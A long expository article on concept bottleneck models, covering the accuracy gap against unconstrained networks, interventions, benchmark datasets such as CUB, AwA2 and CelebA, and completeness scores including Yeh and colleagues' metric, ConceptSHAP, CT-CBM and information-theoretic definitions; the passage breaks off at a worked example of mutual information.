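# Concept completeness and the accuracy lost when concepts are missing

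## Concept bottleneck models and the accuracy gap

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties of the input that people can name and annotate, such as "has a black wing". It then predicts the label from those concepts only. A person can therefore see which concepts a prediction was based on and correct any that are wrong.

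The restriction can lower accuracy because a CBM cannot use whatever its concept list leaves out, while an ordinary image network can use anything in the picture. Researchers have devised completeness scores, which measure how much of the attainable accuracy a list of concepts supports. Can such a score predict how far a CBM's accuracy will fall below that of a network with no concept list?

### From a photograph to a species

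Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and current form. Face and animal recognition systems from 2009 already predicted attributes first, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that almost any end-to-end network can be turned into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when those units' values differ from the human annotations.

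Each input x has k true concept values, c, and a label, y. The concept encoder g maps x to k predicted concept values, and the label predictor f maps those values to a predicted label, f(g(x)).

In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, g is a large image network with 112 outputs. Given a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, it might output 0.97 for "black wing", 0.92 for "yellow crown" and 0.04 for "red belly" (the numbers are invented). The label predictor f is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies the 112 values by 112 learned weights and adds up the products, then predicts the species with the highest total. Anyone can redo the sum to find out how much the yellow crown contributed. The reeds behind the bird may also help identify the species, but f receives information about them only through the 112 values.

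Those values can be hard or soft. A hard concept is 0 or 1, so f would receive 1, 1 and 0 for the three concepts above. A soft concept is the probability, or the raw score from which g computes it. Soft values make training easier, but they allow leakage. The difference between 0.97 and 0.92 can provide information about the species that is not in the true answer, "yes".

### Three ways of training

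Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts.

In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, while f learns to predict labels from the true, annotated concepts. The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect output for the first time. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to g's predictions, which lets f adapt to g's typical errors. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

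label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the annotations, and as λ approaches infinity, the result approaches that of sequential training. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the best label accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high.

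They tested all three on bird identification and on grading the severity of osteoarthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. The x-ray task used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

| Model | Bird species accuracy | Gap to the standard network | Knee grade error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 76.0% | 6.5 points | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 75.7% | 6.8 points | 0.418 |
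| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 2.4 points | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | | 0.441 |
| Standard network without the narrow layer | 82.7% | | 0.443 |

Koh and colleagues described these accuracies as comparable to those of standard networks. That is fair for the knees, where the sequential and joint CBMs were even slightly better. For the birds, it is fair for joint training but overstates the accuracy of the other two methods. The joint model's result on the birds also depends on passing raw scores to f. When the researchers passed probabilities instead, accuracy fell to 77.6%.

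### The accuracy gap and the network to compare with

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of an unconstrained network minus the accuracy of the CBM on the same test data. It measures the effect of the concepts only if the two networks match in every other respect. The standard network in the table is a good match because it has the same architecture as the CBM, including a layer with one unit per concept, and trains on the same images without the concept losses. Koh and colleagues also removed the narrow layer, and accuracy barely changed, so the loss on this task came from requiring each of the layer's 112 units to represent a named concept, not from the layer's size.

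Other papers set up the comparison differently. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) likewise set the weight of the concept loss to zero, but they also give the unconstrained network up to 200 extra units in the narrow layer, choosing the number on validation data. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) list the accuracy gap among the field's main problems and measure it against a linear probe, a single linear layer on top of the same image encoder. This probe is a weaker baseline than a network whose layers are all trained, so a gap of zero is easier to reach.

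Scores from different papers can't be used to calculate the accuracy gap. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unconstrained network identifies 73% of the birds. The joint CBM of 2020 scored seven points higher, but it was built on a different image network from the ResNet50 used in *CBM-Bench*. The difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of concepts, although it would suggest that they improve accuracy.

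### Interventions

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its correct value at test time and recomputes the label with f. Suppose the blackbird's head is in shadow, so g outputs 0.1 for "yellow crown" and the model predicts a different species of black bird. If a person looks at the photograph and sets the value to 1, the prediction may change to the right species. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, well below the standard network's error.

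Interventions matter here for a second reason: they help to tell wrong concepts from missing ones. If the list had no entry for any colour on the head, several black birds might share the same concept values, and a person could correct every value without separating them. As Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) put it in *Measuring What Matters*, "no intervention can correct a concept that is not in the concept set". This gives a simple way to split the gap. Let A_net be the accuracy of the unconstrained network, A_cbm that of the CBM, and A_true that of the CBM after someone has corrected every concept. Then

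A_net − A_cbm = (A_net − A_true) + (A_true − A_cbm).

The last bracket is the accuracy lost to wrong concepts. The bracket before it is the gap that remains when no concept is wrong, and missing concepts are the first explanation to consider. This gap can also be negative, because a person who supplies true values may add information that no network extracts from the image. Skirzyński and colleagues reverse the sign, A_true − A_net, and call the result the gain over a black box.

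The split is cleanest for independent training, because f was trained on true concepts and receives the same kind of input after the correction. In sequential and joint training, f learns from g's predictions, so giving it true values can increase its error. On the knee task, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small λ, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. A poor result after full correction can therefore also occur because the label predictor was not trained on true values.

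### Three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few image datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found the bird dataset CUB in 72 of them, the animal dataset AwA2 in 22 and the face dataset CelebA in 21.

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and sorted them into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Crowd workers annotated every photograph. The annotations are noisy because each came from one worker with no special knowledge of birds, and workers can disagree about whether a colour is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black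 wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

After the vote, each species has a single profile of 112 values, and no two species share a profile, so the true concepts determine the species exactly. Researchers therefore treat CUB's concept set as complete, meaning that once the true concept values are known, the image adds no information about the label. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), for instance, uses CUB as the test case with complete annotations.

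Much of this completeness comes from the vote. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the annotations of individual photographs agree with the species profiles on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, partly because a leg or a tail is often out of view. When they trained classifiers on the per-photograph annotations of the same 112 concepts, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. Noise in the annotations lowers that figure, so it is not a strict upper limit on accuracy. Still, they call CUB concept-incomplete, which seems right for single photographs.

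The profiles also affect interventions, because correcting a bird's concepts from its species profile gives the model facts about the species, including some that nobody could see in the picture. Koh and colleagues limited this by setting attributes to zero when the body part was not visible, but they still described their bird results as optimistic.

Xian, Lampert and colleagues introduced AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) in *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017). According to its page at ISTA, an Austrian research institute, it has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. The values come from an older table of animals and their properties, not from annotating individual images, so every image of an animal has the same values. Some attributes are visible, such as stripes and flippers. Others, such as "fierce" and "solitary", describe the animal's nature, and an encoder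 can predict them correctly only by recognising the animal or something correlated with it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the full set of attributes as complete and make an incomplete version by keeping only some of them.

CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), has about 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling". It has no obvious label to predict from the attributes, so researchers construct one. *Concept Embedding Models* takes the eight attributes whose yes and no answers are closest to even and makes every combination of their values a class, 256 in all. The CBM receives annotations for only six of the eight. Knowing those six perfectly still leaves four possible classes, so if the two hidden attributes were independent coin flips, the best possible accuracy from the concepts would be 25%. The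 real classes are far from equal in size, which makes guessing somewhat easier. Unlike the bird and animal profiles, this concept list is incomplete by design, and the missing concepts are known.

### How often concept lists are complete

*What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), states that a CBM assumes the input adds nothing about the label once the concepts are known. The two tasks from 2020 came close to meeting this assumption because radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they assign the grade, and the majority vote gave each bird species its own concept profile. Near-equal accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence about tasks where somebody just wrote down a plausible list of concepts. Koh and colleagues expected the lists for other tasks to be incomplete. They suggested adding a direct path from image to label,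 but warned that a user could then no longer correct a single concept cleanly.

Later work has mostly treated incompleteness as the normal case. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call it common because concepts are hard to label, and Skirzyński and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the concept sets in popular datasets are complete. The accuracy gap is not inevitable, though. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method that selects concepts automatically, without manual annotation, and compares the resulting CBMs with the unconstrained networks that served as their teachers. The CBMs match or beat their teachers on four of six image datasets and come within two points on the other two.

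PartImageNet, a set of object photographs, is at the opposite end. Alshami and colleagues used 40 object parts as concepts for its 158 classes. CBMs with hard concepts predicted the concepts with 98% accuracy but the classes with only 9 to 10%, against 77% for the unconstrained network. A classifier that received the true concepts reached only about 12%. With that figure as A_true, about 65 points of the roughly 67-point gap remain even when every concept is correct. Yet an ordinary CBM with soft concepts, trained on the same 40 parts, scored 71%, which is 6 points below the unconstrained network.

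## The completeness score and the share owed to each concept

A completeness score combines two accuracies, such as the 12% from true concepts and the 77% from the unconstrained network on PartImageNet, into one number. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a score in a form that researchers still use and criticise.

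Yeh and colleagues designed the completeness score for ordinary trained networks, which have no concept layer. Researchers could already find directions inside such a network that correspond to concepts such as stripes, and estimate with a method called TCAV how strongly a small step in one of those directions would affect the network's score for a class. But ten influential concepts found this way could still fail to account for most of the network's predictions. Yeh and colleagues wanted to measure whether a whole set of concepts is enough to account for them.

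### From a layer to a score

The calculation starts by cutting the network at a chosen layer. The part below the cut, Φ, turns an input x into the layer's activations, and the part above it, h, turns those activations into class probabilities. In an image network the activations come in blocks, one for each patch of the image. The fifth convolution layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 49 blocks of 512 numbers.

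Each concept is a vector of length one in the space of a single block. The inner product of a block with this vector measures how close the patch is to the concept. A small inner product means little except that the patch is not close, so the method sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then rescales the values for each patch to form a vector of length one. Suppose three concepts have inner products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with a patch, and the threshold is 0.2. The last value becomes 0, and the other two are rescaled to 0.89 and 0.45. The values for all patches together are the concept scores, v(x). With ten concepts, 490 concept scores replace the 25,088 numbers in the VGG-16 layer.

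A learned map, g, then turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations for the layer, and h turns those into a prediction. (This g is not the concept encoder of a CBM, which had the same letter earlier.) The weights of h stay as they were. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units for g and trained it to make the final prediction correct, so g does not have to restore the original activations if others lead h to the right label. Let A_concepts be the highest accuracy that any g can achieve in this way, A_model the accuracy of the original network, and a_r the accuracy of random guessing. The completeness score is

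η = (A_concepts − a_r) / (A_model − a_r).

If a network recognises 50 animals with 90% accuracy and the best g reaches 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.89, where 0.02 is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they support the same accuracy as the whole network.

Yeh and colleagues kept h, although it would be simpler to discard it and train a new classifier on the concept scores. They kept it because the completeness score then depends on the structure and weights of the network they want to explain, and because training g alone takes much less computation.

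### Scoring concepts against the labels

Yeh and colleagues add that the score can also describe a dataset without reference to a particular network. This version omits Φ and h, and g maps concepts directly to labels. It suits CBMs better because their concepts are annotated properties, not directions in a layer, and g serves as the label predictor. Yeh and colleagues don't define the denominator precisely, but the natural choice is the accuracy of an unconstrained network trained on the same task.

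For PartImageNet, with 158 classes and a chance level of 0.6%, this gives (12 − 0.6) / (77 − 0.6), or about 0.15. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that remains when every concept is correct:

A_net − A_concepts = (1 − η) × (A_net − a_r).

Here that is 0.85 × 76.4, or the 65 points found earlier. A real CBM's gap can be larger because its encoder makes mistakes, or smaller because of leakage.

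On the bird dataset CUB, this version of the score depends heavily on which annotations are used. With the species profiles, A_concepts is 100%. The standard network reaches 82.5% and chance is 0.5%, so the score is 1.21. It exceeds 1 because the profiles contain more information than the network extracts from a photograph. With the annotations of individual photographs, A_concepts is only 37.5% and the score falls to about 0.45, even though the list of concepts is the same. A score for "the CUB concepts" is therefore ambiguous unless the annotations are specified.

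### The parity example

Yeh and colleagues use an example from logic to explain why a set of concepts needs its own score. The example has m independent concepts, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Someone who knows all m values can work out the label every time, so η = 1. If one value is hidden, it is equally likely to make the total odd or even, whatever the other m − 1 are. The best possible accuracy is then 50%, the same as guessing, so η = 0. With ten concepts, a list of nine therefore has the same completeness score as an empty list.

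Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that one cannot score concepts individually and add up the results, because every parity bit scores 0 alone and the full set scores 1. The example is also a problem for TCAV, which assumes that the output changes roughly in proportion to each concept. Yeh and colleagues point out that TCAV might miss the parity concepts altogether.

### ConceptSHAP

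If concepts matter only in combination, how much of the score belongs to each? Yeh and colleagues borrowed an answer from game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its members. Their version, ConceptSHAP, adds the concepts one at a time in a random order and records how much η rises when each one joins. A concept's share is its average rise over all possible orders. For concept i in a set C of m concepts,

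s_i = Σ_S [ (m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of C that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and no others, come before i in a random order.

With two-bit parity, the bits can be added in two orders. In either order, the first bit adds 0 to the score and the second adds 1, so each bit's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. With m bits, only the last one added raises the score. Each bit is last in 1/m of the orders, so its share is 1/m.

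The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the full set.
- Symmetry: two concepts get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others gives the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that never changes the score gets 0.
- Additivity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

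Additivity lets Yeh and colleagues break the shares down by class. They compute a score for each class from its examples alone, and the average of these scores, weighted by class size, equals η. A concept can have a large share for rabbits and almost none for whales.

A concept's share does not show how far the completeness score would fall without that concept. If two concepts are exact copies and either one determines the label, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½, just like the two parity bits. But removing one copy leaves the score at 1, while removing one parity bit lowers it to 0. Anyone who wants to shorten a CBM's concept list needs the scores of the shorter lists as well as the shares.

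Alshami and colleagues measure something closer to removal in *CBM-Bench*, for CBMs that learn their concepts without annotations. They rank concepts by how much masking each one changes the raw score of the true class on average. They then mask the concepts one after another in this order and track the accuracy. They also start with every concept masked and restore them step by step. They consider completeness stronger when a few concepts provide most of the evidence. Because they do not retrain the label predictor after a removal, the curves show how one trained model uses its concepts, not the accuracy that a shorter list of concepts could support.

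*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) objects to using deletion tests of this kind to judge explanations of ordinary networks. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it, and may disturb other concepts. It can also produce a combination of values that never occurs in real data, and the network's output for it may mean little. Retraining g for each set of concepts, as the definition of η requires, largely avoids this last problem but takes far more computation.

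### Shapes, animals and film reviews

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues used the score to find concepts as well as to judge them. They trained the concept vectors and g together to make the recovered predictions as accurate as possible. Accuracy alone would not ensure that the results were understandable, so they added a term to the training objective that rewarded concepts whose closest image patches lay very near the concept vector and penalised concepts for pointing in similar directions.

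The cleanest test used artificial images. Each of 15 kinds of shape appeared in an image with probability one half, in random colours and positions. The network had to predict 15 yes-or-no targets that depended only on the first five shapes, so the concepts that mattered were known in advance. One target was whether shape 3 was present, and another was whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present.

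Yeh and colleagues had each method find five concepts and showed the results to 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. For each concept, a student saw the ten closest image patches and picked the shape they had in common. Each student judged two methods, so eight students judged each method.

| Method | Correct shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the majority, out of 5 |
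|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Principal components | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE, on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, on image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |

ACE is an earlier method that clusters pieces of images and ranks the clusters with TCAV. The students agreed almost perfectly about what its image segments showed, but only a little over half of the shapes were relevant to the task. Some methods also returned the same shape twice. Concepts can be easy to recognise and still form a poor set, which is the reason to have a completeness score. However, the sample is small, and the students only had to name simple shapes.

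For a more realistic test, Yeh and colleagues took a network that classifies the 50 animals of AwA, the predecessor of AwA2, with 90% accuracy. Their method searched for 70 concepts instead of using the dataset's 85 attributes, and 53 remained after they removed near-duplicates. The exact Shapley formula would require scoring 2^53 subsets of these concepts, about nine quadrillion, so they estimated the shares by regression. Of the methods they compared, theirs found the concept set with the highest completeness, which stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings for the added term.

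Several of the 53 concepts responded to backgrounds rather than parts of animals. One responded to grass and was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and others responded to sky or sea and to a grey surface like asphalt. A person listing body parts would leave out these clues, just as they would leave out the reeds behind the blackbird. A high completeness score for this network therefore partly reflects its reliance on backgrounds, which a CBM built from body parts could not use.

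The third experiment used IMDB film reviews and a network that classifies them as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Each part of the input was ten consecutive words. Four concepts were enough for a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%, given that chance is 50%.

| Concept | Frequent words in the closest passages | ConceptSHAP share | Mean output after adding such passages |
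|---|---|---|---|
| 1, direct criticism | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2, milder negative remarks | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3, mostly about the plot | see, love, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4, strong praise | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The four shares add up to about 0.90, although the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to 0.97.

For the last column, Yeh and colleagues added five typical passages for one concept to the end of every test review. The network's mean output, which is higher for more positive reviews, was 0.516 before the addition. Passages for concept 1 lowered it most, but concept 2 had the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 does not explain well. Blunt criticism may strongly affect the output but add less to completeness if most reviews containing it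 are easy to classify anyway.

### The choice of g

The definition uses the best possible g, but researchers can only train one and hope that it comes close. If training goes badly, the score is too low. The score also depends on which kinds of g they allow. In the two-bit parity example, a network with a hidden layer can compute the label exactly, so η = 1. A linear rule using the same concepts can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives 75% accuracy and η = 0.5.

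This matters for CBMs because many of them, including the bird model of Koh and colleagues, have a linear label predictor. A score computed with 500 hidden units may overstate the accuracy such a model can reach. If the score is meant to predict the gap of a particular CBM, g should have the same form as that CBM's label predictor.

Kumar and Ahuja tested how a trained g behaves. They built three explanations of the last layer of an image network fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. The first used the layer's own weights as both the concept vectors and the concepts' importances, so it should be perfect. The second kept those vectors but gave them random importances, and the third was entirely random. For each explanation, they measured how often the class predicted from the concepts matched the network's prediction. They compared the results for a g like that of Yeh and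 colleagues, which had about a million learned parameters, and for a plain weighted sum of the concept values.

| Explanation | Agreement with a learned g | Agreement with a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 9.0% | 100% |
| Own weights, random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% |

With the learned g, the random explanation scores very high and the perfect one very low. In the top row, the weighted sum shows that the concept values contained what the last layer needed, so the low score comes from how g was built or trained, not from the concepts. Using a different training loss did not help, and agreement fell to about 6%. In the bottom row, g recovered the predictions, so the random directions must have preserved the necessary information. The high score correctly measures sufficiency, but it does not measure whether a person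 could follow the explanation. As the middle row shows, the completeness score cannot detect wrong importances because it does not use importances.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the rule combining the concepts should be as simple as possible, because it stands in for the reasoning a reader must do. By their linear standard, the concepts that Yeh and colleagues' method found on this task matched the network's prediction for only 6.3% of images. This is a fair criticism of the score as a test of explanations, but it applies less directly to CBMs, where the label predictor is part of the model and anyone can inspect it.

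There is also a way to limit the uncertainty about g without finding the best one. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure incompleteness as an error: the smallest average difference (root mean square) between the network's outputs and any function of the concepts. Suppose that a decoder turns the concept values back into the layer's activations. Then

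smallest possible error ≤ error with this decoder ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The error with the decoder comes from running h on the reconstructed activations. It is at least the smallest possible error, because the decoder followed by h is one of the allowed functions. L is the largest factor by which h can magnify a change in the activations, so the error with the decoder is at most L times the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction is exact, the concepts are complete with respect to this network.

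The guarantee works in only one direction, because a set can reconstruct a layer badly and still be complete if the part it loses doesn't affect the output. The limit may also be too loose to help. Yeh and colleagues note that two nearly identical sets of activations can lead a deep network to very different outputs, which means that L can be large.

### The chance level

The choice of a_r can change the score a great deal when the classes are unequal in size. Suppose 80% of the patients who take a medical test are healthy. A network diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and the best rule based on the concepts gets 85%. The score is 35/40, or 0.88, if a_r is the 50% accuracy of tossing a coin, but only 5/10, or 0.5, if a_r is the 80% accuracy of calling everyone healthy.

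If a_r is the accuracy of a coin toss, an empty list of concepts scores 30/40, or 0.75, because a rule with no concepts can still call everyone healthy. Setting a_r to the accuracy of the best constant guess avoids this. Yeh and colleagues define a_r only as "the accuracy of random prediction", so a score on an unbalanced dataset is hard to interpret unless its author states the value of a_r.

### A formula for a single concept

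For the simplest case, no training is necessary. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, consider one concept c and one yes-or-no prediction h(x), both coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. They also replace the true label with the network's own prediction, because they want to explain what the network does, whether or not it is right. The first term of the numerator, A_concepts, then equals

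½ + ½ × ( |E[h | c = 1]| × P(c = 1) + |E[h | c = −1]| × P(c = −1) ),

where E[h | c = 1] is the average prediction among inputs that have the concept.

The formula gives the accuracy of guessing the more common prediction among inputs that have the concept and the more common prediction among those that don't. Suppose 40% of images show stripes, and the network predicts "zebra" for 90% of these and for 5% of the rest. The average predictions are 0.8 and −0.9, and the formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.93. Counting directly gives the same result, since the guesses are right for 90% of the striped images and 95% of the others. With the network's own predictions as labels, A_model is 100%, so if chance is 50%, η is 0.43/0.5 = 0.86.

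The score measures a concept's importance by how well the concept determines the prediction, which Feng and colleagues call sufficiency. They prove that, under certain conditions, a continuous version of TCAV is close to the average value of the concept among inputs with a given prediction, and they link this average to necessity. Sufficiency and necessity can differ widely. For example, being a cat is necessary for being a Persian cat but far from sufficient.

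The formula uses only predictions and concept annotations, so it also works for a model whose internals are secret. The strategy extends to several concepts, with one group for each combination of values, and gives the best accuracy achievable from the concepts. But the number of combinations doubles with each added concept, so most groups soon contain too few examples for reliable counts.

### Complete sets that people can't understand

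The definition of η doesn't require the concepts to be meaningful. Kumar and Ahuja's random directions are one example, and principal components are another. Yeh and colleagues prove that under very strict assumptions these components, which compress a layer with the least possible error, also maximise a close relative of the completeness score, yet they often aren't meaningful. Yeh and colleagues think a high-scoring set that people can't make sense of is still useful, because it may show that the network relies on something hard to put into words.

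CBMs avoid part of the problem because people name the concepts in advance, but a similar problem arises when a model has a side channel, which is a set of extra units that feed the label predictor alongside the named concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) discusses a completeness score for these models based on information instead of accuracy. The score is high when the side channel adds little information to what the concepts already contain. If the side channel encodes the same concepts in a form people can't interpret, the score can be 1 even when the model bases its predictions on the side channel. The paper therefore proposes a separate measure of how much the model uses the side channel.

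### Adding concepts until the set is complete

The methods so far score an existing set of concepts. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) instead uses completeness to decide when to stop adding concepts. Its method, CT-CBM, turns a trained text classifier into a CBM.

CT-CBM needs a stock of candidate concepts. A small language model can supply them by listing the topics of each text, and CT-CBM then groups similar topics. For instance, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" are both grouped under "supernatural entities". CT-CBM scores each candidate by multiplying its importance to the original classifier's predictions by the accuracy with which a simple linear rule can detect it in the classifier's internal representation. At least 99% of the training texts contain at least one concept from the starting set.

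CT-CBM then works in rounds, each time training one model that predicts the label from the concepts alone and another that also has a side channel. If the concepts-only model reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, CT-CBM stops and discards the side channel. Otherwise it adds more concepts and trains both again.

Bhan and colleagues compared the result with C3M, an earlier method that uses every concept in its list. In the comparison below, both methods used the same annotated concepts and BERT, a language model from 2018.

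| Task | Unconstrained classifier | C3M (number of concepts) | CT-CBM (number of concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 91.0% | 90.1% (41) | 90.6% (12) |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 99.4% | 99.5% (63) | 99.5% (18) |
| Contract clauses (Ledgar) | 95.6% | 97.0% (78) | 96.1% (13) |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% (57) | 56.7% (15) |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% (68) | 92.7% (14) |

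On four of the five tasks, 12 to 18 concepts are enough to come within half a point of the unconstrained classifier or beat it. On the medical abstracts, the gap is six points, even though CT-CBM treats its 15 concepts as complete. This can happen because the stopping rule compares the concepts-only model with the version that has a side channel, not with the original classifier. If the 95% rule also held on the test data, the version with the side channel scored at most 59.7%, at least three points behind the original classifier. C3M, which uses all 57 concepts, had exactly the same accuracy as CT-CBM. With DeBERTa, a larger language model, the gap on this task shrank to 2.6 points.

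The rule is also more lenient than it sounds, because it does not subtract chance accuracy. On a balanced two-class task where the reference model is right 90% of the time, a model at 85.5% would pass, though its chance-corrected score would be 0.89. A weak reference model makes the rule even easier to pass. When Bhan and colleagues applied CT-CBM to a classifier based on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the CBM reached 91.1% accuracy on the news topics, while the original classifier reached only 85.7%. The resulting ratio above 1 reflects how well the original was trained more than it reflects the concepts.

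Bhan and colleagues tested how much CT-CBM's choice of concepts matters by replacing the importance values with random numbers and repeating the procedure ten times. Accuracy averaged 90.5% on the news topics, 99.5% on DBpedia and 91.7% on the film genres, and only the film genres lost as much as a point. The models' ability to detect their concepts changed more. On DBpedia, the detection score (F1, which combines missed concepts and false alarms) fell from 92.9 to 78.6. Many different short lists of concepts therefore give almost the same accuracy on these tasks. Either the candidate concepts overlap heavily, or the soft concept values leak label information whatever the concepts are called.

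## Information about the label versus accuracy in predicting it

The completeness score counts correct predictions, although a complete concept set is defined by its information about the label. Accuracy usually rises with information, but a concept can carry much information about the label without improving accuracy.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely labels has 3 bits, since three well-chosen yes-or-no questions settle it. If some labels are more common than others, there is less to be uncertain about and the entropy is lower. The general formula is

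H(Y) = −Σ P(y) × log₂ P(y),

where the sum runs over all labels y. For a label that is "yes" a quarter of the time, this gives 0.81 bits.

The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the concept values. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). Completeness depends on how much the input x adds for someone who already knows the concepts:

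I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,X).

A concept set is complete if this quantity is zero. With the species profiles, CUB's concepts are complete because H(Y|C) is already zero, so the photograph cannot reduce it further. But a complete set does not have to determine the label. If radiologists give different grades to knees that look the same, some uncertainty about the grade remains even when the x-ray is known. The ten knee concepts are still complete if adding the x-ray does not reduce the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known.

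Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists usually lack some information about the label, citing the fact that even CBMs with automatically generated concepts are less accurate than ordinary networks. This evidence is suggestive, but encoder mistakes or an overly simple label predictor can also cause such a gap when no information is missing.

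### The best accuracy from the concepts

Suppose someone knows the true concept values and exactly how often each label occurs with each combination of values. The best they can do is to guess the most common label for the combination in front of them. The accuracy of this rule is

A*(C) = Σ P(c) × max P(y|c),

where the sum runs over all combinations c and the maximum is over labels. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, use the standard names: the rule is the Bayes classifier, and its error rate, 1 − A*(C), is the Bayes risk. Adding a concept can never lower A*(C), because the rule is free to ignore it.

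A*(C) is the highest value that A_concepts, the accuracy in the numerator of the completeness score, can take. The two are equal if the score uses true concept values and allows g to be any function. A restricted or imperfectly trained g can be less accurate, so its test accuracy is only a lower bound on A*(C), although a lucky choice of test examples can raise it above that.

A*(C) can rarely be computed directly from data. It could be calculated from the same frequency counts as mutual information, but Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) explain in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that estimating mutual information from these counts gets harder as the numbers of classes and values grow. One variable with four values and a label with three classes require 12 joint counts, but seven yes-or-no concepts and 200 species require 25,600, more than twice the number of photographs in CUB.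 Researchers therefore train a classifier on the true concepts. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) calls such a classifier an oracle and reports that its accuracy on a constructed dataset was lower with five concepts than with nine.

If I(Y;X|C) = 0, then A*(C) is at least as high as the best accuracy achievable from the input, because once C is known, seeing the input does not change any label's probability. A*(C) can also be this high when I(Y;X|C) > 0, as the next example illustrates.

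### A concept that adds information but no accuracy

Let c1 and c2 be independent concepts, each true half the time, and the label be "yes" exactly when both are true.

| Known concepts | Remaining uncertainty | Information about the label | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 bits | 0 | 75% |
| c1 | 0.50 bits | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| c1 and c2 | 0 | 0.81 bits | 100% |

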